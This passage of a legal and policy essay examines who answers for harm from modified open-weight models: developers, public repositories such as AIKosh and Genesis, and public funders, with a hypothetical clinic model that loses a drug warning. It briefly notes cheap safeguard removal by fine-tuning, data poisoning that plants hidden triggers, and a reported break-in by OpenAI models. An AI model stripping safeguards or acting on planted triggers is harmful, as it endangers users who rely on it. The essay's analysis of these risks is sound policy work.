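There is no formula for choosing a zone, so the developer has to weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues openly accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, which leaves a lot of room for a company that wants to release its product.

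In their framework, Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a released model to cause harm. They also say that modifiers, hosts and deployers need their own safety processes. They describe the developer's duty to prevent harm in detail, but do not say who should compensate the victims.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that a small group of partners would get access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

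Tse and colleagues use this as their example of a staged release. Z.ai helped write the framework, so the example is partly the company's assessment of itself.

The delay gave partners a chance to find problems while Z.ai could still fix them. But the model card lists scores on 16 capability tests and no results from the safety evaluation. Outsiders cannot tell from it whether Z.ai measured the safety gap, how large the gap was, or what changed during the two weeks.

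A staged release also only postpones the developer's loss of control. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register to use their models with the strongest hacking skills, while Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. Z.ai said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. It can enforce that on its own servers, but it is hard to see how it could do so on a downloaded copy. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the public weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model...* (2026).

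The licence does little to change this. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, it allows fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review by Z.ai only for businesses that offer the model as a service and have revenue above $10 billion. A small team that removes the safeguards and uploads the result would not need a review.

A model's size may offer more protection for now. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each, so few people can afford to retrain it. Its Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in a month but listed only 3 fine-tunes and 37 quantised versions, though there may be others that are not listed. A model with 8 billion parameters, like the one in the clinic example, lacks this protection because a volunteer can modify it at home.

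### How California tried to cover derivatives

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have made the original developer legally responsible for preventing some harms from derivatives. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause such harm.

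Under the bill, a modifier became a developer only if it fine-tuned one of these models with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. For a model just above the bill's main threshold, that amount of compute is close to the EU's one-third test. The bill was meant to leave the original developer responsible for smaller changes, whereas in the EU probably nobody has to account for them.

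The wording did not quite achieve this. The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning stayed within the 3 × 10²⁵ limit and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes cheap fine-tunes, including those that remove a model's safeguards for less than a dollar. That was presumably a drafting mistake. It might not have mattered much for testing, because the developer's safety protocol had to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include removing safeguards, with no minimum cost.

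The bill required the developer to be able to shut down only the copies of its model that it controlled. But the bill also voided contract terms that made users take on the developer's liability as a condition of access, so an indemnity like AIKosh's would not have shifted liability for a breach of this law.

The bill might not have applied to governments, because a developer had to be a "person", which the bill defined as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. If Genesis-Science-1 had been large enough to qualify, Arcee could have been its developer under the bill, but the Department of Energy apparently could not have been.

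Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Both objections concern which models the bill covered, and neither addresses whether a developer should be responsible for models derived from its own.

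A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It also starts at 10²⁶ operations, counting initial training and later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the developers' duties, which are to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a developer to take care over what others make from its model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

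### What public laboratories can afford

Critics of developer responsibility point out that no developer can foresee every use of its model, but a developer can foresee the common kinds of change. The clinic's consortium could have expected a medical fine-tune, but could hardly have expected a merge with one particular chatbot. A duty to test for common changes would cover the fine-tuning but perhaps not the merge.

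Cost is a harder problem for public laboratories. Tampering tests need people who know how to attack models, and Tse and colleagues also want outside auditors to have full access to the weights. OpenEuroLLM's €20.65 million is about €1.1 million for each of its 19 participants and has to cover much more than safety. A company may recover the cost of testing from its customers, but a consortium that gives its model away has to take the money from training or research. If the duty were heavy enough, the consortium might not release the model.

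Withholding a model also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after guardrails prevented leading American models from helping. The weak safeguards that CAISI found in GLM-5.2 may be part of why it was useful to the defenders. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights make it easier to adapt models to languages that commercial developers neglect, which matters a great deal to public projects in Europe and India.

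Supporters of developer responsibility can reply that the duty should grow with the model's capability. Under the framework, a model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation, with the community largely governing itself. California's thresholds apply the same principle more crudely, using training compute as a stand-in for capability. Training OpenEuroLLM's Prelude on 10 trillion tokens takes about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the amount at which SB 53 starts to apply.

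This largely answers the objection about cost, but it does little for the patient. The clinic's model is also far below California's threshold, and one case of internal bleeding is far from a mass-casualty event. Scaling by capability makes sense for harms that require exceptional capability, such as a biological weapon. But a fairly weak model can still give lethal advice about ibuprofen, and that danger depends more on who relies on the model and whether anyone checks its answers than on its capability.

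The consortium could still reasonably have a modest duty to publish its test of drug warnings, report how well the warnings survived some trial fine-tunes, and update the download page when someone reports a fault. It had already written the test and run it on the original model, so publishing it would have taken little work.

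## The view that the repository is responsible

People who hold the host responsible argue that it has practical powers nobody else in the chain has. The ministry could have made the consortium's test of drug warnings a condition of uploading a medical model to its repository, while the consortium could publish the test but could not make the volunteer or the clinic run it. People who hold this view also argue that a state host gives users a reason to rely on it.

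### What a host can do that others cannot

In the clinic example, the ministry's repository held the consortium's original model, the university's fine-tune and the volunteer's merge. The ministry could have asked all three about warfarin and ibuprofen and seen where the warning disappeared. The consortium did not know the merge existed, and the clinic may not have known about the earlier models.

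A host can also set conditions for people who have few legal duties. The volunteer probably has none under the EU AI Act, but must accept the repository's rules to upload there. The host can refuse a model, ask for more information, put a warning on the download page or remove the model later. Removal stops new downloads from that site but does not erase existing copies. Tse and colleagues describe distribution platforms and deployers as "the main remaining levers" once a developer has released the weights.

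The case for holding a repository responsible is stronger when it carries a government's name. A clinic that finds a medical model on a ministry's website may reasonably assume that somebody has reviewed it. Under AIKosh's terms, users download at their own risk, but the Indian flag and the words "Government Of India" appear above those terms. A state usually opens a repository because it wants people to use the models, so it cannot easily disclaim responsibility for the trust they place in them.

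A model can reach its users without going through the host, since the university could have emailed its model to the clinic. Some AIKosh entries appear to redirect users to Hugging Face, so the Indian government could delist those models but not take down the files. A host has the most influence over people who look for models on its site because they want a source they can trust.

### How model hubs have moderated

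*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines how three private platforms decided what to host: Hugging Face, GitHub (a software site), and Civitai (a site for image-generation models). The cases date from 2018 to 2023, and the platforms often made up rules as they went.

In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. Three days later, the company's chief executive suggested leaving the model up with stronger warnings but disabling the feature that let visitors try it on the site. Staff eventually blocked all access because they had found no licence or access control that would limit the model to research.

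By mid-2023, Hugging Face had a long list of restricted content and also considered a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Gorwa and Veale found that if a model had any plausible good use, platforms generally preferred to limit access to it rather than remove it, for example by requiring a login or switching off one-click deployment. Platforms also enforced licence terms, added filters and discussed their policies in public. But anyone who downloads a model can usually remove the filters, and Hugging Face did not verify the contact details that some developers required from downloaders.

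Enforcement was uneven. Civitai, which reportedly had fewer than ten employees, promised human review of new images made with models of real people, but apparently only if the uploader had labelled the model as depicting a real person. In 2019, GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women, but several copycat versions were on the site in 2023.

Gorwa and Veale also note that a moderator can judge a model by what its developer intended, by what people have done with it, or by what it could do. The moderator can often judge intention from the model's description, but needs outside evidence or tests to judge the other two. The volunteer's merge was meant to be a friendly chatbot with medical knowledge, so it would have passed easily on intention, and only a test of its answers would have exposed the problem.

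Tse and colleagues report that hubs still have trouble keeping an original model's use restrictions attached to the derivatives people upload. But they see hubs as important for oversight because outside researchers can find models and their documentation there.

### Four duties a host could have

A host could have a duty to check models before admitting them, label them honestly, respond to reports, or track the models derived from them. These duties differ greatly in how much work they require, and a host could reasonably have some of them without the others.

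Before admitting a model, the host would confirm who is uploading it, scan the file, ask which models it came from, and either run safety tests suited to its stated purpose or demand the results. Suppose a ready-made test takes half a day to run, as in the earlier example of the consortium's published test. AIKosh has grown by about 15 models a month, so testing each new model would take seven or eight working days a month. Testing Hugging Face's two million models would take a million working days, or about 4,500 years of one person's work. Automation would reduce both figures, but Gorwa and Veale saw little evidence in 2023 that platforms could easily automate a serious analysis of a model.

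So a small public collection can run checks that a huge open hub cannot. But half a day is enough for only one kind of test, and a national repository may hold models for farming, speech and law as well as medicine. Each field needs its own test and someone who understands the results. A sensible compromise would be to require tests only for models that contributors present as suitable for medical or other high-stakes uses. The volunteer could avoid the test by describing the merge as a general chatbot, although the host might notice that one of the merged models was a medical model.

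To ensure honest labelling, the host would require each contributor to state what the model came from, what they changed and which tests they ran on their version. If the contributor listed no tests, the host would mark the download page "not tested". For the merge, the host might note that the consortium had tested the original for drug warnings but nobody had tested the merged version. The clinic would then have known to check the merged model's drug warnings.

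This requires little more than a few form fields and some of the contributor's time. AIKosh's voluntary links between related models already do a small part of this. The main weakness is that contributors can lie or make mistakes. The label should therefore show who supplied each piece of information, and the host could check a sample. On the same assumption, retesting one in ten of AIKosh's new models would take less than a day a month.

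To respond to reports, the host would need a way to receive them, staff who can reproduce a fault, the authority to act quickly and a way for the uploader to object. Gorwa and Veale suggest "evidence packs", templates that tell people what to include when they report a model. The clinic's pack might contain the exact version of the model, its settings, the patient's question, the answer and a pharmacist's explanation of the danger. The ministry could then probably repeat the test within hours.

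The cost depends on how many reports arrive and how hard they are to assess, neither of which the host controls. Handling reports fairly also costs money. In 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos, after a complaint from the US recording industry, then restored it, apparently after taking legal advice. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar complaints. A repository with a few hundred models would need much less money, but it would still need access to medical and legal experts. This duty would also have come too late for the patient in the example, though it could protect later patients.

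To track derivatives, the host would record which models each upload came from, and perhaps who downloaded them, so that it could warn people about a fault. This is fairly easy within one repository if contributors name the parent models. If they don't, software can sometimes infer a model's parent from its weights, and developers can put a watermark in the weights. Tse and colleagues say people can defeat both methods with some effort. The host also loses track of a model when someone passes the file on privately.

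Tracking people rather than models raises a privacy problem. AIKosh may give contributors the name and email address of anyone who downloads their work, along with information about its use. It authenticates individual accounts through a separate login service, so its records may be more reliable than the unverified details that Hugging Face collected. A ministry could use these records to warn a clinic about a dangerous model, or to find out who is studying a politically sensitive one. Letting people subscribe to warnings would avoid some of the privacy problem but miss those who did not sign up.

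Labelling is the easiest of the four to justify because it takes little effort and leaves the decision to the user. Responding to reports is hard to argue against once someone has shown the host a specific danger. The case for admission checks depends much more on the size of the repository and how the model is used.

### Removal at AIKosh and review at Genesis

AIKosh mainly deals with problems after publishing a model. Copyright owners can email a notice, after which AIKosh may remove the item and suspend repeat infringers. AIKosh's terms describe no comparable procedure for someone who finds that a model gives dangerous advice. That person could flag the model as "harmful", but the terms set no deadline for a response and do not require AIKosh to test the model.

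Waiting for complaints works better for copyright than for safety. A film company knows its own films and has a financial reason to look for copies. A patient harmed by an AI assistant's answer may not know which model the assistant uses, or even that the answer was wrong.

The Genesis programme reviews contributions before it accepts them. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, each application goes through five gates:

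1. Scientific fit
2. Rights and handling
3. Expert and evaluation readiness
4. Technical integration
5. Final programme selection

These gates apply to the materials for making a model, such as scientific text, training tasks and tests. They are not described as a check on finished models. An organisation that wants to offer a finished open-weight model emails the department instead, and the portal's only stated condition is that the model should have transparent provenance.

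None of the gates is named for safety, and the portal does not define them further. "Rights and handling" probably concerns ownership and confidentiality, while "expert and evaluation readiness" probably concerns whether specialists and tests are available. Reviewers may well consider safety under one of these headings or in the final selection, but the department has not publicly committed them to doing so.

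The timetable also left little time to check data in the first round. Applications for foundation-stage data closed on 14 August 2026, and successful applicants had to deliver the data by 28 August. The application form collected only descriptions of the data, so reviewers could not use it to examine the data. The department may inspect the data after delivery. Inspection would matter for safety because a few hundred malicious documents can give a model a hidden trigger.

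Other rules cover some of the gap. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, explain that the order behind the programme requires the department to follow supply-chain security, cybersecurity and classification rules on its science platform, and to vet outside users. But they add that the government had not finished updating its oversight of biological research that could be misused. Vetting users and securing computers would not reveal whether a model gives bad medical advice.

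Genesis's review is therefore more systematic than AIKosh's, but it covers the materials used to build models rather than finished models. Neither has published a requirement to test how a model behaves before the public can download it.

### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers that supply these products commercially. It also creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, which is the closest thing in EU law to a set of rules specifically for organisations that support free software.

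Under the definition reproduced in OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, a steward must be an organisation, not an individual, and must not be the product's manufacturer. One of its purposes must be to give systematic, sustained support to the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial activities. It must also ensure that those products remain viable.

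The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) lists hosting software among the forms of sustained support. Under the draft, however, a foundation can be the steward of one project and have no duties for another that it hosts, if it does not systematically support the second project or ensure its viability. A ministry that only stores hundreds of other people's models is therefore unlikely to be the steward of most of them, while a consortium that maintains its own software for years is much more likely to qualify.

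Hosting alone does not make the ministry a manufacturer either. Under Recital 20 of the Act, merely hosting a product on an open repository does not make it available on the market. The Commission takes a similar position on uploaders who share open-source code on a public repository, and the final guidance keeps it as a general rule, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide. Open Source For You reports that public funding alone does not change this.

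Under the draft, free software can count as commercial if the publisher requires users' personal data for purposes other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A European publisher that copied AIKosh's practice of sharing downloaders' details for "usage insight" might have to consider this rule, although a non-profit body could still be exempt.

A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the effective handling of vulnerabilities, according to the European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). It must also cooperate with the authorities. Its reporting duties depend on what support it gives:

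- A steward that provides only non-technical help, such as organising events or managing a brand, has no mandatory reporting duty.
- A steward that runs the project's computer infrastructure must report severe security incidents.
- A steward that supplies engineers must also report vulnerabilities that it knows attackers are exploiting.

Stewards are exempt from the Act's administrative fines, as the European Commission confirms on its open-source web page. They can still face an order to correct a breach, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a guide from a compliance company.

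Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Stewards may not have to report until December 2027, because their duty comes from Article 24, which extends parts of the manufacturers' reporting rules to them and doesn't apply until then.

It is also unsettled whether the Act covers model weights. It defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", and the Commission's draft describes code as instructions for a computer. Weights are numbers that a program uses, not instructions in the ordinary sense. On that reading, the Act could cover the program that runs a model but not a file containing only weights. One could argue that the two form one product because the program is useless without the weights. The draft's discussion of software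 does not address this. Orrick reports that the Commission may publish separate guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act.

Even if weights are software, a model may not qualify as open source under this Act. The Act requires openly shared source code, and it is unclear whether a model's source code is the weights, the program that trained them, or the training data as well. A developer that publishes only the weights might therefore qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption but not meet this Act's definition of open source.

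None of this would have helped the patient. A steward might have to report a break-in where attackers replaced the model on the ministry's servers, but there would be no security breach if the model just stopped warning about warfarin. The steward category is a useful precedent for light duties scaled to the support an organisation gives, but it would need new duties about model behaviour.

### EU rules for hosting services

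Under the Digital Services Act, another EU law, a service that stores information for its users can be liable for their illegal content only if it knows about the content, or about facts that make the illegality apparent, and fails to act quickly. Gorwa and Veale explain that this knowledge must be specific. A notice has to be precise enough for a diligent operator to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal or factual investigation.

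Article 8 of the Act prohibits any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or actively look for illegal activity. But hosts must offer an easy way to report illegal content and must explain their decisions to affected users. The heaviest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than a national model repository is likely to have.

These rules fit a model that reproduces child abuse images better than they fit the volunteer's merge. A model that gives bad medical advice is not necessarily illegal content, and the ministry might need a pharmacist to confirm that the advice was wrong. So a report from the clinic could give the ministry a good reason to act without triggering its duty under this law. The protection also covers only content from users, so it would not apply to a model the ministry made itself.

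A free, state-run repository may not count as a hosting service, because the Act applies to services "normally provided for remuneration". The payment need not come from the user. In *McFadden* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice applied similar rules to a shop that offered free Wi-Fi to advertise its business. But in *Humbel* (1988), the court held that teaching in the state school system was not a service provided for remuneration, because the state paid for it mainly from public funds and was not trying to make a profit.

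A repository that a ministry runs entirely on taxes looks more like the school than the shop. But private companies sell model hosting, which supports calling it a service "normally" provided for payment. Whether the Act covers the ministry's repository seems to be an open question. If it doesn't, the ministry has no duty under the Act to provide a reporting system, but it also loses the Act's protection from liability.

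### Censorship, closure and implied promises

Critics worry that a duty to check models would turn hosts into censors. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that apparently imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. The company relied on an underlying tool's licence, which banned political activities. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether the complaint came from the tool's developer, a government or someone else. They argue that the model could also have produced satire considered legitimate in many countries.

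The danger is greater when the host is a government, because it could use a safety rule to remove a model that mocks its ministers. AIKosh already bans content that is "otherwise objectionable", which could cover almost anything. A public host can reduce this risk by using narrow, published tests, giving reasons for each removal and allowing appeals to someone outside the ministry. It can also label a model instead of removing it. Most developers could still publish elsewhere, so losing a place in a state catalogue is less serious than a ban.

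The duty's effect is also limited because people can share models on other sites. Gorwa and Veale describe Shoggoth, a model-sharing network designed to resist moderation. When Meta limited its LLaMA model to researchers, people soon shared it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Checks by a public host will not stop a determined attacker, but they would be more useful to a clinic that wants a reliable model and has no reason to avoid the checks.

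Repositories are more likely to close if the law requires every host to run every test. A ministry with a small budget might shut its repository or accept models only from large institutions, which would exclude the volunteer. The estimates for AIKosh suggest that modest duties need not have this effect, but a duty to guarantee each model's safety easily could.

Checking also creates expectations. If the ministry marks a model "verified", the clinic may skip its own tests, even if the ministry only scanned the file for viruses, so a cautious lawyer might advise the ministry to check nothing. Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act partly removes that incentive. Under it, a host does not lose its protection from liability merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content in good faith and with care. But Article 7 does not protect the ministry from the consequences of its own misleading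 label, and whether an injured patient could sue over one depends on national liability law.

The better answer is to make the label precise. If it reads "This version gave the correct warning on 97 of 100 drug-interaction questions", the clinic knows what the ministry tested and can decide whether three failures are too many, which it cannot do from "Verified safe". Avoiding checks would not remove the implied promise, since some users will trust a model simply because they found it on a government website.

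## The view that the public funder should pay for harm

Some people think the public body that funded the model should pay the hospital bills of the patient who has already been hurt, even if that body did nothing wrong. A more precise label would help future patients but would not cover those bills. This view concerns only compensation, so it is compatible with giving the clinic, the consortium or the host a duty to prevent harm.

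### Why the public might pay

A shared model brings small gains to many people and large losses to a few. Suppose that 2 million people a year use medical assistants built on models from the ministry's repository, that bad answers seriously injure 20 of them, and that each injury costs €200,000. The injuries cost €4 million in total, or €2 per user. Almost anyone could afford €2, but a €200,000 bill could ruin the patient, or the volunteer if a court ordered the volunteer to pay.

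The volunteer is probably too poor to be worth suing, or "judgment-proof" in legal terms. The clinic may be insured, but its insurer could argue that the university or the volunteer was at fault, and settling that could take years.

The state encouraged people to modify the models and could expect a few of the modified versions to hurt someone, though it couldn't know which versions or whom. If it went ahead because the public would benefit overall, there is a good argument that the public should also bear the losses.

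One weakness of this view is that taxpayers would subsidise businesses that profit from free models. Charging those businesses for the cover would mostly solve this. Another weakness is that a research fund that only provided money had less control over the model than anyone else. Supporters can accept this, because they want the funder to pay out of fairness, not as a penalty for carelessness.

### Proposals for AI

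Nobody seems to have made this argument for public model repositories, but several people have made it for other kinds of AI. Tran comes closest in *Who Foots the Bill?*, which proposes state-backed compensation for people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under official supervision with temporary exemptions from some laws. Tran objects that the companies currently bear most of the cost when a test that followed the rules hurts someone. A repository also involves the state in other people's experiments, but anyone may download an open model, without the supervisor and known list of participants that a sandbox has.

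Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose a guarantee fund because it is hard to assign responsibility under liability law for harm that nobody could foresee. They also describe legal scholar Tracy Pearl's proposal for a fund for victims of self-driving cars, paid for by a tax on sales. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares no-fault funds for harm by AI agents with ordinary lawsuits and with legal immunity for companies that accept audits. According to Claw Times, a draft South African policy in April 2026 proposed an "AI Insurance Superfund" modelled on the country's fund for road accident victims.

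*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) recommends that governments openly take on the role of insurer, because they cannot credibly promise to refuse relief after a major disaster and so are already exposed to the cost. For example, two cargo ships exploded in Texas City in 1947 and killed hundreds of people. The US Supreme Court held that the government was not liable, but Congress then passed a special law to compensate the victims. Congress is unlikely to do the same for a single bleeding patient.

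### Suing the US government

A government cannot normally be sued without its consent, under a doctrine called sovereign immunity. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act lets people claim against the government for harm that federal employees carelessly cause at work, roughly as they could against a private employer. The employees are generally immune from such claims. The government paid about $525 million under the Act in the 2022 financial year, according to *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, an overview for Congress (Contino and Kuersten, 2023).

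The Act has more than a dozen exceptions. The most important covers "discretionary functions", meaning policy choices. Courts apply it in two steps, which the Supreme Court's *Berkovitz by Berkovitz v. U.S.* (1988) set out:

1. Did the employee have a choice? If a federal law, regulation or policy prescribed exactly what to do, the exception does not apply.
2. If there was a choice, was it the kind that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost? If so, the government is immune.

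In that case, a two-month-old baby caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required. The officials had no discretion to skip that requirement, so the exception did not block the claim. The Court contrasted this with an earlier case in which the aviation regulator had chosen to spot-check planes because it lacked the resources to inspect them all. That was a policy choice, so the government was immune even though planes it had certified had accidents.

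The Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Gaubert* (1991) broadened the exception in practice. The largest shareholder of a failed Texas savings bank sought $100 million, alleging that federal regulators had chosen its managers badly and interfered in its daily business. A lower court had allowed the claims about daily business because it thought only high-level planning was policy. The Supreme Court held that routine decisions can involve policy too. If the rules give an official a choice, courts presume that the official based it on policy. Contino and Kuersten explain that it does not matter whether the official thought about policy or whether the choice was careless.

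A second exception covers misrepresentation, including careless false statements. In *Neustadt* (1961), a family bought a house after seeing an inaccurate federal appraisal, and the Supreme Court held that they could not recover their loss from the government. A patient might argue that the exception does not cover physical injury, because courts have mostly applied it to financial losses.

The patient also has to show that someone was at fault. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), people in North Carolina sought compensation for damage from the sonic boom of military planes. They could not prove carelessness in planning or flying the flight, so they relied on strict liability for dangerous activities. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the Act covers only a "negligent or wrongful act or omission", whatever state law provides. The patient would therefore need to prove more than that a federal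 model was defective.

Finally, the Act excludes claims "arising in a foreign country". In *Sosa* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion applies to any injury suffered abroad, even if the negligence took place in the United States. People can download a federal model anywhere, but a patient harmed by one in a European clinic could not sue under the Act.

### The lighthouse case

The best precedent for the patient is the Supreme Court's *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). In October 1951, a tug ran aground on an island off Louisiana, and seawater caused $62,659.70 of damage to the fertiliser on its barge. The owners blamed the Coast Guard, saying it had failed to check the lighthouse properly or warn ships that the light was out.

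The government argued that it should not be liable for an activity that only governments carry out. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. The Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it did so and sailors relied on it, it had to take due care to keep the light working. If the light failed, it had to take due care to discover this and either repair the light or warn people.

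A public repository looks similar in some ways. The government does not have to run one, but when it does, it invites people to rely on it. The dissenting judges pointed out that an official list had described the light as "unwatched", but the majority still let the case proceed. This suggests that an "as is" notice on a download page would not necessarily defeat a claim.

The lighthouse case supports this view less than it seems to. The government had conceded that the exception for policy choices did not apply, so the Court did not have to decide that question. After *Gaubert*, the government would be unlikely to make that concession about a repository. Sailors also knew exactly what the lighthouse was for, while a repository might promise only to store files. The comparison would be much closer if the government had published a safety test for the model and undertaken to keep it up to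 date.

### A flawed model in a federal repository

Suppose the clinic and its patient are in Ohio, and federal employees run the repository. The result would depend heavily on what went wrong:

- **No testing:** The agency decides not to test medical models because it has too few staff. It is probably immune, like the aviation regulator that chose spot checks.
- **A broken rule:** A binding rule requires drug-interaction results for every medical model, and an employee publishes one without them. The exception for policy choices would probably not protect the agency, just as it did not cover the missing vaccine data.
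- **A careless mistake:** An employee uploads the wrong file, or never opens an email reporting the fault. This is closer to the lighthouse. Contino and Kuersten give the similar example of an inspector who takes a smoking break instead of checking a machine.
- **A decision not to warn:** The agency reads the report, weighs the danger against the model's usefulness and leaves the page unchanged. It is probably immune, because courts often treat decisions about warnings as policy.
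- **A false label:** The page wrongly states that the model passed the test. The agency would probably rely on the exception for misrepresentation. The patient could reply that the real fault was careless testing, but might lose if the label was the only link between the test and the injury.

A patient who overcame these exceptions would still have to prove carelessness and show that it caused the bleeding. State law, here Ohio's, would also have to impose a similar duty on a private host. Democracy Forward's *FTCA Common Defenses* (2026) lists the lack of a private equivalent among the defences the government commonly raises.

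These rules give an agency an awkward incentive to avoid making testing mandatory. It could be liable if it writes that staff "must" test every medical model and they forget, but it is probably immune if it writes that they "should consider" testing. The Genesis programme has no published testing requirement, so a patient would currently have no mandatory rule to rely on.

Funding someone else's work exposes the government to even less liability. In *Orleans* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a community organisation did not become part of the federal government just because it was federally funded and had to follow federal rules. A university that used a federal grant to train a model would probably be in the same position. If the university was careless, the patient could sue it, but that carelessness alone would not let the patient sue the agency that gave the grant.

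### Contractors at the national laboratories

Private companies, universities and non-profits manage 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories under contract. The Tort Claims Act covers carelessness by federal employees but not by independent contractors. According to Contino and Kuersten, most courts distinguish the two by asking whether the government could control the details of the contractor's daily work. If a contractor's scientists trained the model and decided which tests to run, a claim against the United States would probably fail.

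The patient could sue the contractor instead, under ordinary state law. The contractor might rely on a defence from *Boyle* (1988), in which a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers known to the manufacturer but not to the government.

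The defence would be a poor fit for a model, because a department might specify the model's size and scientific purpose but is unlikely to specify how it should answer a question about ibuprofen. Contino and Kuersten also report that courts have been less willing to protect non-military contractors.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (April 2026), the Supreme Court refused to extend the defence. A soldier had sued a military contractor over a suicide bombing by one of its workers at a US base in Afghanistan. The military had required the company to hire Afghans, but the soldier alleged that the company had been negligent, and the Court let the claim proceed. It explained that contractors usually have a constitutional defence only when someone sues them "precisely for accomplishing what the Federal Government requested", according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp.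 et al*. A laboratory contractor would have a better argument if the department had ordered it to release the model without a medical test.

Under its standard terms for laboratory contracts, the Department of Energy generally reimburses the contractor for claims by outsiders, unless the contractor's managers acted in bad faith or failed to use prudent business judgment. A patient who won against the contractor could therefore be paid with public money, even though a direct claim against the government would have failed.

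### India and Germany

Article 300 of India's constitution allows people to sue the state, but courts have traditionally exempted "sovereign" functions. In *Kasturi Lal* (1965), the Supreme Court refused compensation for gold that the police seized and a constable then stole. In *Nagendra Rao* (1994), it limited this immunity to core functions such as justice and policing. A company could run a site like AIKosh, so the immunity probably would not cover it. AIKosh's disclaimers would not bind the patient, who would still need to prove carelessness.

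In Germany, the state is liable under Article 34 of the constitution and section 839 of the Civil Code when an official breaches a duty owed to the injured person. If the official was merely negligent, the state generally pays only when the injured person cannot get compensation from someone else. A patient with a good claim against an insured clinic would have to pursue the clinic first. State liability would help a patient whose clinic had gone bankrupt, but only if an official had also been at fault.

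### How the vaccine injury fund works

None of these systems gives the patient a reliable claim against a public funder that did nothing wrong, but a no-fault fund would. Tran models the proposal on the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 1986, when manufacturers were facing many lawsuits and some had stopped making vaccines, which threatened the supply. It has since paid out more than $5 billion.

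The US vaccine injury compensation program is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, so the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. An injured person, or someone acting for them, files a claim against the health department, and a specialist court official decides it.

The claimant does not need to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. The programme has a table of injuries and time limits. If a person has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of the measles vaccine, for example, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For injuries not in the table, the claimant must show that the vaccine probably caused them. In either case, the injury must have lasted more than six months, required both a hospital stay and surgery, or resulted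 in death.

A similar fund for AI models might look like this:

| Part of the fund | Vaccines | AI models |
|---|---|---|
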